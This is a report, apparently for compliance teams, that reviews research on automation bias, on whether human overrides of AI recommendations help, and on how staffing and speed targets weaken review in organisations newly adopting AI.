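Very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than their less experienced colleagues, but still got more than half of those cases wrong. The results were more encouraging in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

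*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers a way to interpret such mixed results. It uses signal detection theory to separate two parts of a judgment: sensitivity, which is how well a person tells a real problem from a harmless case, and threshold, which is how much evidence the person needs before saying yes. The study compared an AI that gives recommendations with one that helps people weigh hypotheses themselves. Recommendations shifted people's threshold towards acceptance without making them more sensitive. Experts were more sensitive than novices, but their threshold shifted just as much.

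A senior analyst may therefore be better at reading an account history and still accept less evidence once the AI recommends dismissal. Accuracy figures can hide this, because accepting less evidence doesn't reduce accuracy when the AI is right.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Asking reviewers to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer seems to be one of the best-supported remedies, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier work in which it reduced over-reliance. But when the heart-sound experiment tested it directly, participants who judged first were no more accurate overall than those who saw the AI's answer straight away. In the last ten recordings they did worse, with 52% correct against 65%. That gap comes from 24 people in each group and from the recordings with mismatched graphs, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that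 a bank can't assume it helps.

Despite this result, the first judgment still has some value, since in the later recordings the damage came when people revised it. A bank could keep the analyst's first judgment on file and send every disagreement with the AI to a second person, instead of letting the analyst quietly change their mind. Nobody appears to have tested this in compliance work, and doing it for every alert would be expensive.

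### Explanations

Explanations hardly helped reviewers see where the AI went wrong in the 457-clinician trial. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate with the biased model alone and 63.9% accurate when the model also explained its predictions, a difference too small to rule out chance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) point out in *From model failure to system harm* that the explanations were images.

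Simple explanations also had little effect in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which 86 doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. An AI suggestion changed what they prescribed, but adding an explanation of which patient data mattered most had no further effect. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to whether the explanations had influenced them. A buyer who asks users in a pilot whether they like the explanations will therefore learn little about how the explanations affect their decisions.

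Written reasoning has done better in at least one test. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which doctors who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate on radiology cases than those who saw its standard output, and about 12 points more accurate than those without the model. A list of possible diagnoses helped least. These figures are averages over the model's right and wrong answers, so they don't measure how many of its mistakes the reasoning helped doctors catch.

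*Trusting the Tool* cites research that may reconcile these findings. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone, and can increase it otherwise. In the house painter's alert, the explanation "the customer sold a flat" is hard to check. A reviewer could check "The contract on page 2 names the buyer as X, and the payment came from Y" in a few seconds, but an AI that could write this sentence would probably not have recommended dismissing the alert. The reviewer therefore mostly needs help with the comparisons the AI didn't make.

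### Fraud analysts at an online shop

The research closest to compliance work comes from online retail, where analysts decide whether to accept card payments that a model flags as doubtful. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts, real transactions and the company's risk model. Accuracy rose when the analysts saw explanations. But the researchers had selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

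Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same analysts and gave them new transactions at the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could now escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. Some saw random or irrelevant explanations, to check whether the content mattered at all. The researchers also replaced plain accuracy with a measure of the money lost:

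percent dollar regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue if every decision had been right

On this measure, letting through a $2,000 fraud counts a hundred times as much as a $20 one. The three explanation methods had no detectable benefit. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so the fraud rate alone may not explain the difference. Still, the two studies give a buyer reason to be wary of a vendor's test on balanced data.

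Neither experiment shows how often analysts catch mistakes the model is confident about. The model approved 82% of transactions on its own, and the analysts mainly saw those it was unsure about. They also worked on card fraud, where many errors are discovered because the owner of a stolen card disputes the charge. A bank gets no such signal when it wrongly closes a laundering alert, so it couldn't calculate its dollar regret.

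### Warnings and confidence displays

A general warning that an AI system is unreliable is easy to give but seems to achieve little. It doesn't identify which outputs a reviewer should doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

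A signal tied to the individual case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the trial in Pakistan with a second one, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic light was based on ratings from three language models from other developers. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who didn't see this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

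The gain covers both sound and flawed advice, so it already reflects any harm the signal did to doctors' handling of correct recommendations. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. Schlicker and colleagues also gave their participants an accuracy figure, which may have done harm once the AI was no longer that accurate, so the traffic light is more likely to have produced the gain.

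Its success also depended on the other models spotting the errors. The researchers had inserted these by hand, and a second model has a good chance of noticing an error planted in an otherwise competent answer. When the errors are not planted, different models may make the same ones. If three models read the house painter's file and all match the amount to the contract without comparing the names, the analyst will see a green light. Before buying such a feature, a bank should find out how often the checking models disagree with the main one in cases where the main one made a real error.

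### Lowering the cost of a correction

Some experimental evidence supports making rejection as easy as acceptance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewing alerts carries higher stakes than labelling data, so an analyst may put up with more effort, but an escalation usually takes much more effort than a few extra clicks.

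### Is "automation bias" the right name?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that "automation bias" is the wrong name for the ordinary effect of wrong information. On this view, a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT might have followed the same diagnosis from a colleague or a textbook. The trials on heart sounds, mammograms and written cases can't show whether this is right, because none of them gave a comparison group the same wrong advice from a person.

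The intensive-care experiment did include advice from people. AI suggestions had a statistically significant effect on doctors' prescriptions, but seeing what other doctors had prescribed did not. This hints that AI advice influences doctors more than advice from other doctors, though finding that only one effect is significant doesn't prove that the two differ.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that, in public-sector decisions, people did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher, and varied whether an algorithm or a human expert had made it. A second experiment confirmed the result.

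That second experiment also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, whether from the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. A third experiment, with civil servants shortly after a Dutch scandal over discriminatory use of an algorithm, did not find this pattern. *'Just like I thought'* found a related pattern among Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed a mock crime-prediction system when its predictions matched their professional intuition. Explanations had no effect on their trust.

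The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If analysts miss errors because they defer to machines, a bank could help by making them more sceptical of AI. If wrong information misleads people whatever its source, scepticism about AI won't be enough, and analysts will need a quick way to check the facts, including those in a colleague's summary. The evidence slightly favours the second view, and fact-checking would help under either. Analysts may also adhere to the AI selectively, letting a wrong dismissal pass when the customer looks respectable to them and a wrong escalation pass when the customer's name or nationality already makes them suspicious. An average catch rate would hide these differences between customers.

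### Evidence from working clinics

Studies in working clinics are more encouraging than laboratory studies. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's report on their patients with the notes of doctors who had not, and found that the two sets could not be reliably told apart. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

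Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that, in data from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Of these, 67 ended up in the final documentation. Clinicians kept out the other 48, or about 42%, though they may not always have done so because they spotted the danger. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious harm attributed to the AI. Many mistakes that clinicians miss evidently do no lasting damage, or none that shows within two weeks.

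### What carries over to compliance

In the experiments, wrong outputs made up 30% of the suggestions in the mammogram study and half of them for the misled doctors in Pakistan. Compliance teams face a very different mix of right and wrong outputs. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), a case study of a bank, cites the widely held view that over 90% of money-laundering alerts are false positives. At that rate, an AI that recommended closing every alert would be right more than 90% of the time.

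Analysts find it hard to trust their own doubts when the AI is rarely wrong. These illustrative figures show who is right when the two disagree, assuming that an analyst working alone judges 90% of alerts correctly and that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

| Per 1,000 alerts | AI wrong in 2% of cases | AI wrong in 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst disagrees and is right | 18 | 450 |
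| Analyst disagrees and is wrong | 98 | 50 |
| Share of disagreements in which the analyst is right | 16% | 90% |

In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, reviewers who stick to their own judgement when they disagree with the AI are right nine times in ten, compared with about one time in six at the bank. An analyst who learns from experience to defer to the AI is making a sensible choice on each alert, but will let through nearly all the errors the bank employs them to catch. Analysts can avoid this by checking a fact that can settle the disagreement, such as the buyer's name, because a vague sense that something is off will usually be mistaken.

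Compliance analysts also have longer queues than the doctors in Pakistan, who had only six cases and more than 12 minutes for each. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconsistent, though an editorial accompanying the 457-clinician trial assumed that reviewers with less time would catch fewer errors. The effect may depend on how hard the output is to check. If so, a tight schedule would lead to the most missed errors on alerts like the house painter's, where the analyst has to open and compare documents.

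Many compliance tools now explain their reasons in fluent prose. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds money mules, people who let criminals pass money through their accounts. Three full-time analysts used it for a month and said that its written narratives gave clear guidance and made alerts easier to sort. The share of alerts worth pursuing rose from 61% to over 89%. The paper reports no test of how the analysts responded when a narrative was wrong. Saving effort helps when the narrative is right, but it may mean that nobody opens the file. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent research in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

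Finally, analysts get little feedback, and feedback alone may not be enough. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) covers two experiments in which an AI wrongly labelled patients as highly or less sensitive to a treatment. Doctors then saw how the patients fared. In the first experiment, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective for the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice. Analysts who see the AI's risk label next to each case's outcome could misread their own results in the same way. A bank that sets up feedback should have someone judge a share of the closed alerts without seeing the label, then show analysts how often the AI was wrong.

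## When people override an AI, are they usually right?

Studies of courts and retailers mostly find that overriding an algorithm makes results worse on average. Studies of child protection have found the opposite. Overrides tend to help when the person has relevant information that the system lacks, as compliance analysts sometimes do. None of this research comes from a bank's compliance team, but most of it covers professionals making real decisions, unlike most of the experiments on whether reviewers notice errors.

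### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

After an arrest, an American bail judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 such cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or committing a new offence, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

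These overrides are hard to judge because only one of the two possible decisions can be checked. If a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, the release looks like a mistake, but a detained defendant can do neither, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Banks have the same problem with closed alerts, because they investigate an alert only if someone escalates it.

Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift. Every judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, but some released far more than others. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among the defendants that judge released. They count missing court or being arrested as misconduct. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This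 gave them an estimate of the misconduct rate if every defendant had been released, including those the judges detained.

They then repeated the exercise for defendants below each of a series of risk scores, to estimate what would have happened if the court had followed the algorithm alone at different release rates. Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm:

effect of a judge's overrides = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants

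A positive result means the overrides made things worse. Using the same release rate for both keeps the comparison fair to lenient judges, who may prefer to release more people without being any worse at telling who is risky.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than it would have been without their overrides. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so luck doesn't explain the differences between judges. The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others and were no more experienced.

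*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that 62 judges is a small sample. The estimates for individual judges are also too noisy to identify the 10% reliably. These judges had little opportunity to learn anything new about a defendant, because they generally decided from a short report before the hearing, and the hearing lasted less than five minutes. An analyst with the full customer file and time to read it is in a better position.

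A bank would struggle to copy the method. The judges released 83% of defendants, and many released nearly all of those with low scores, so the researchers had to extrapolate only a short way. If a bank's analysts escalate a tenth of their alerts, the bank learns something about that tenth, but extrapolating from 10% to 100% would be mostly guesswork. The bank would learn more by re-examining a random sample of closed alerts.

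### What happened when shops allowed overrides

Retailers can judge overrides more easily, because they see within days or weeks whether a product sells. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Merchants' overrides of the company's decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The losses came from mature and declining products, while overrides for products in their growth stage increased profitability, probably because a tool has years of sales data for an old part and very little for a new one.

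At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices and category managers can override it with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked these overrides for some products. The first covered only the half of overrides that the company's own forecasts ranked lowest. Over 15 days, blocking them reduced revenue by 60% but raised profit by 237%. The experiment was too short to show what happened to stock left over at the end of the season.

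The second experiment covered the whole product range and blocked every override in the treatment group. Among products that managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. But blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, so managers had been right to make those. Managers followed fashion trends that are hard to turn into data, but they also set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm could adjust its prices to each market.

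Copying Zalando by blocking overrides that look bad in advance would be dangerous for a bank. Zalando based its ranking on its own forecast of the profit margin at each price, and could check that ranking against sales. A bank has no comparable figure for closed alerts. The nearest equivalent would be to block overrides wherever the AI is most confident, which would stop the analyst from escalating the house painter's alert. Sending unusual overrides to a second person would be safer.

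Some overrides come from habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, examined seven clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara. A pricing tool had raised revenue by almost 6% in a pilot, but after the rollout managers often ignored its recommendations. They still followed an old rule of thumb about how quickly stock would run out, although their goal was revenue. Showing them the expected revenue made no detectable difference until Zara added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret. The share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted then rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%, and revenue rose too. Similarly, an analyst who has escalated every payment from a certain country for ten years may keep doing so when the AI already takes the country into account.

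Other overrides come from pressure. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe how managers at a car-parts retailer overrode 48% of a model's recommendations about which parts each shop should stock. Overrides that were probably wrong made up 38% of all decisions, or about four in five overrides. Managers did better with new products and with parts that had volatile demand.

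The retailer supplied both its own shops and independent ones, whose owners were careful with cash and suspected the model of being a sales ploy. Managers overrode the model equally often for both, but only 7% of the overrides for the company's own shops removed a part the model recommended stocking, compared with 37% for independent shops. Many of those parts would probably have sold. In a bank, the pressure to override might come from a relationship manager who fears losing a wealthy client and wants an alert closed.

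A recommendation can also change how risky it feels to disagree. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases with and without an algorithmic recommendation to the judge. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing how risky certain decisions are for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows one can point to it if the case goes wrong. An analyst who rejects a recommendation to dismiss gives up that defence. A bank's override records may therefore omit cases in which analysts had good doubts but didn't dare to act on them.

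### Child-protection workers who corrected a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a fault in software that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used since 2016. The tool scores calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, to help call workers decide which families to investigate. The county later discovered that the tool had been calculating some inputs wrongly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked how workers had handled the calls that the tool had scored wrongly.

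When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60% of cases for investigation if the true score was higher than the one displayed, and around 30% otherwise. They had evidently noticed something that the displayed score did not reflect. The investigators' decisions support this, as they opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same range.

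Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-scoring cases for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 57% of the cases flagged by mistake, not far below the 66% for all flagged cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers heard the call and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Most of the errors were small, and the study looked back at past decisions, so it can't establish which of these conditions mattered most. Access to the original records is the easiest condition for a bank to provide.

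In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a randomised trial with 4,681 reports to child protection. Teams of about five workers could consult a risk score for some families but not others, and were free to ignore it. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families, but they redirected investigations towards children at greater risk without simply following the score. Grimon and Mills also analysed the teams' notes and found signs that the score had freed the teams to discuss what it didn't cover, such as recent changes in the family.

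The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons. Grimon and Mills estimated how such a group would have done and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have alone. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial's main result, but it is one of the few such comparisons based on real decisions with serious consequences.

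### Knowing something the system doesn't

Private information, the economists' term for facts that a person has and the algorithm lacks, explains much of the pattern. The car-parts merchants knew something about new products, Zalando's managers knew about trends, and the call workers had heard the caller. When people have no such information, an override mostly replaces the algorithm's weighing of the facts with their own, which is often worse.

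A 2023 experiment in Peru also suggests that such knowledge is valuable. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes how the country's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally assign cases to legal analysts, let an algorithm do so for a randomly chosen group of analysts. The share of cases these analysts finished on time was about 5 percentage points lower, compared with an average of about 40%. Managers had been giving complex cases to more experienced analysts, while the algorithm balanced workloads instead. The result is statistically uncertain (p = 0.07 in one test). The experiment also replaced managers' assignment decisions altogether, and Ferreira and Cermeño León note that a system of recommendations with an override might perform differently. They mention compliance as a field with similar working conditions.

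Advisers at Georgia State University also appear to have used what they learned in meetings with students. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, estimate that two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on facts unavailable to an algorithm, such as students' money problems. Their statistical test checks only a necessary condition for expertise, so it can't prove that the advisers had expertise.

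People who have private information also have to judge how much it matters. Angelova and colleagues found that strong and weak judges treated the facts in the algorithm's score in much the same way but differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was much use in predicting their risk. Weaker judges, but not stronger ones, also became stricter with other defendants for several shifts after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

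The same weakness appears outside the courts. Schechtman and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and others in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own information was valuable and too little when it wasn't.

In compliance work, useful private information might be a phone call in which the customer couldn't explain a payment, or a laundering method too new to appear in the AI's training data. The house painter's case is slightly different, because the AI had the contract and the payment record but didn't compare the names. The person gains an advantage there, as in Allegheny County, by looking at the source instead of the summary. A supervisor can ask any analyst who overrides the AI which fact it lacked or misread. An analyst who can't name one may still be right, but the retail and bail studies suggest this is unlikely.

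This advantage can shrink if a bank connects its AI to call notes and company registers. The analyst then has less information that the AI lacks, and is likely to be right less often when they disagree.

### What happens when the AI is better than the person

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies that compared people, AI and the two together. Most of the studies used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but adding people made results worse when the AI was better.

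Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) published a new version in *AutoAnalysis*, based on 420 papers about generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from far fewer comparisons, and results varied widely between experiments. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the task, although this finding is exploratory.

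In a JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors, doctors who correct it are likely to make care worse (covered in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026). They cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone, but concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. One of the four runs the health company Curai Health, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI.

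The argument deserves to be taken seriously in compliance, where an AI may well become more accurate than the average analyst. But average accuracy is a poor measure when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other, and a reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth having.

### How many false overrides can a bank afford?

In the earlier illustrative example, 200 of the 10,000 closures the AI recommends are wrong, and reviewers who catch 60% of these miss 80. If the reviewers also wrongly reject 3% of the 9,800 correct closures, they add 294 needless escalations, and total errors rise from 200 to 374.

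Overrides reduce the number of errors only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they create. If p is the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong and c is the catch rate, the break-even point is

break-even false-override rate = c × p / (1 − p)

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.2%, so reviewers who wrongly reject more than about one in 80 correct closures add more errors than they remove.

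This treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a missed case costs k times as much as a needless escalation, the bank can tolerate k times as many false overrides:

break-even false-override rate = k × c × p / (1 − p)

With k = 10, the limit rises to about 12%, and the reviewers in the example are well below it.

| | AI alone | With overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 200 | 80 |
| Needless escalations | 0 | 294 |
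| Total errors | 200 | 374 |
| Cost if a missed case counts as 10 and a needless escalation as 1 | 2,000 | 1,094 |

The overrides almost double the number of errors and nearly halve their cost.

A ratio of ten is an assumption, but a wrong closure is likely to do more harm than a needless escalation. A needless escalation takes investigators' time and can hurt an innocent customer if the bank files a report or restricts the account, but the investigators can still correct the mistake. After a wrong closure, the customer can keep moving criminal money through an account that now looks cleared, and the bank may have failed in its legal duty to report. The ratio falls when investigators are overloaded, because each needless escalation then delays a real one.

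The limit also depends on how good the AI is. With the catch rate still at 60%, it changes as follows:

| Share of the AI's closures that are wrong | Break-even at equal costs | Break-even if a missed case costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 32% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 3% |

A bank that upgrades its AI and keeps the same reviewers may therefore find that overrides which used to pay off no longer do.

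By the same reasoning, if a missed case does ten times as much harm as a needless escalation, escalating a single alert against the AI's advice is worthwhile whenever the AI has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being wrong. In the earlier calculation, where the AI erred in 2% of cases, the analyst was right in 16% of disagreements. That is above the threshold, so an analyst who wants to limit the damage should escalate, even though deferring to the AI would make them right more often.

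These sums leave out reviewers' time. In the example, overrides save the equivalent of 906 needless escalations, but the bank has to pay for 10,000 reviews. If a needless escalation takes three hours of staff time, the reviews are worthwhile only if each takes less than about 16 minutes. A bank whose reviews take longer could review only the riskier types of alert.

The calculation reverses when the AI recommends escalation and the analyst wants to close the alert. A correct override then avoids one needless escalation, while a wrong one leads to a missed case. At the same cost ratio, the analyst should be at least 91% sure that the AI is wrong. A long queue or an impatient relationship manager also pushes analysts towards closing alerts. A bank could reasonably let one analyst escalate an alert that the AI would close, but ask for a second person's agreement before closing one that the AI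 would escalate.

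## Why do overrides fail in organisations new to AI?

Organisations that have just adopted AI often give reviewers the power to override it, then arrange the work in ways that make overrides unlikely. Nobody appears to have followed a compliance team through its first two years with AI and counted the errors its reviewers missed. The best evidence comes from software development, medicine and public administration, and some explanations for failure are still plausible inferences.

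### Most compliance teams have only just started

Compliance Week and konaAI's *AI & Compliance Survey* (2026) asked 193 leaders in compliance, ethics, risk and audit how long their teams had used AI for compliance tasks.

| Time using AI | Share of compliance teams |
|---|---|
| Not using it yet | about 30% |
| Less than six months | about 27% |
| Six to 12 months | 24% |
| One to two years | 15% |
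| More than two years | 5% |

More than 70% of the teams that used AI had therefore done so for less than a year. About a quarter of all respondents said their organisation used AI with strong governance, another third said moderate, and a quarter said limited. Respondents named executives (48%) and boards (15%) as the main drivers of adoption, so the push came mostly from people senior to those who would have to review the output. KonaAI sells AI tools for compliance, which gives it an interest in showing that teams need help, and the sample of 193 respondents is small.

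In the same month, a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found a more mature industry, with 81% of financial firms adopting AI at some level and 40% having reached the Scaling or Transforming stage. The two results are compatible because this survey describes whole firms and the other describes compliance teams. A bank can count as advanced because its programmers and call centre have used AI for years, even if its sanctions analysts started only recently.

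Strategy also seems to lag behind use. Wolters Kluwer (2026), another company that sells compliance products, surveyed 148 financial institutions. About 32% had AI or machine learning in production, but only 12% described their strategy for it as well defined and resourced.

AI agents make organisations less likely to start slowly. The Cambridge researchers found that 52% of financial firms were already adopting agentic AI, though most of these were still running pilots. Some compliance teams may therefore have to supervise AI that acts on its own before they have learned to check AI that only gives advice.

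### Spending the savings before they exist

Organisations usually justify buying an AI tool by the staff time they expect it to save. Managers can cut staff because of that expected saving before anyone has measured how long a proper review takes.

Suppose ten analysts at a bank work seven hours a day and together review 140 alerts, spending half an hour on each. The vendor expects a review with AI to take ten minutes, so the bank keeps four analysts, who have 12 minutes per alert. But a review careful enough to catch the AI's errors takes 20 minutes, because someone still has to open the documents. Four analysts can do only 84 such reviews a day. They must either glance at the other 56 alerts or rush all 140, and because the AI is usually right, nothing visibly goes wrong.

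The bank would create the same problem if it kept all ten analysts but adjusted its monitoring rules to produce 420 alerts a day, because the analysts would then have ten minutes for each alert.

Once managers have reported the savings to the board, they have a reason not to reopen the question. KonaAI's chief executive, Vincent Walden, warns compliance leaders that their own chief executive or finance chief will soon ask why they still spend labour on tedious tasks. A compliance leader under that pressure will find it hard to report that reviews take twice as long as promised, though this is an inference. Researchers have measured what happens when volume outgrows the number of reviewers.

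### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 such changes by 802 developers.

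The company reached its target in the tenth month. Engineers did not revert a larger share of changes than before, and the researchers found no sign that unusually many bug fixes followed AI-written changes. AI output can therefore grow rapidly without quickly leading to visibly worse results.

However, review suffered. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

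| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. That isn't proof of rubber-stamping, since a good change may need no comment. But reviewers also had more to read, because the typical change had grown from 35 to 61 lines.

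He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss defects and incidents, so they say they can't rule out some harm to quality. They also chose a company with unusually favourable conditions, including no limit on spending for AI tools and many new code repositories.

This example may also be a poor guide for banks, because reverting a change is an override after the fact and happens only if someone notices a problem. People often notice faulty software because it crashes or annoys customers, but a wrongly closed alert does neither. If a bank tripled its alerts and cut back its reviews, the number of alerts it later reopened might not change, however many cases it missed.

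### Michigan's automatic accusations of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software accuse people of fraud with no human review. It launched the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. MiDAS applied rules that people had written and did not learn from data, but the case still shows what can happen when an organisation trusts automated decisions before checking them.

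MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. It could spread those wages evenly over the quarter, including weeks when the person had no job. For example, someone who earned a total of $6,000 in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would seem to have earned about $460 in each week of March.

The system then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could automatically find them guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. According to press accounts, the agency also shed about a third of its staff around the time of the launch, which left fewer people to handle objections.

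The agency later re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It released these figures in 2017:

| How the agency had made the finding | Findings re-examined | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Some sources, including the federal appeals court's 2019 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, cite a higher figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier check of about 22,000 automatic findings.

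Human involvement did not necessarily halve the error rate. The agency did not assign cases to people at random, so the cases that staff handled may have been stronger from the start. "Some human involvement" also doesn't mean that anyone examined the evidence or could have stopped the accusation.

The 44% also doesn't measure how many errors staff caught, because it covers only the accusations that went out. The published figures are consistent with staff catching most of the errors or none of them. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong before staff saw them, and staff dropped only wrong ones. They would have had to drop about 73 of the 85, or 86%, to bring the share of wrong accusations down to 44%. But if 44% of the accusations were already wrong when staff received them, and staff approved everything, they caught no errors.

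The people MiDAS accused had good reason to complain, and some of them sued, but the agency still let the system decide alone for almost two years. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. An AI that wrongly closes money-laundering alerts misses possible crimes instead of accusing innocent people. This gives nobody a reason to sue, so the error could continue for much longer.

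### When an override costs the analyst time

A speed target can discourage overrides even if nobody intends it to, because rejecting a recommendation takes longer than accepting it.

Suppose a bank expects an analyst to clear 60 alerts in a seven-hour day, and accepting a recommendation takes five minutes while overriding it takes 30. An analyst who accepts everything finishes in five hours. Each override adds 25 minutes, so the analyst can make at most four a day and still meet the target, however many errors the AI makes.

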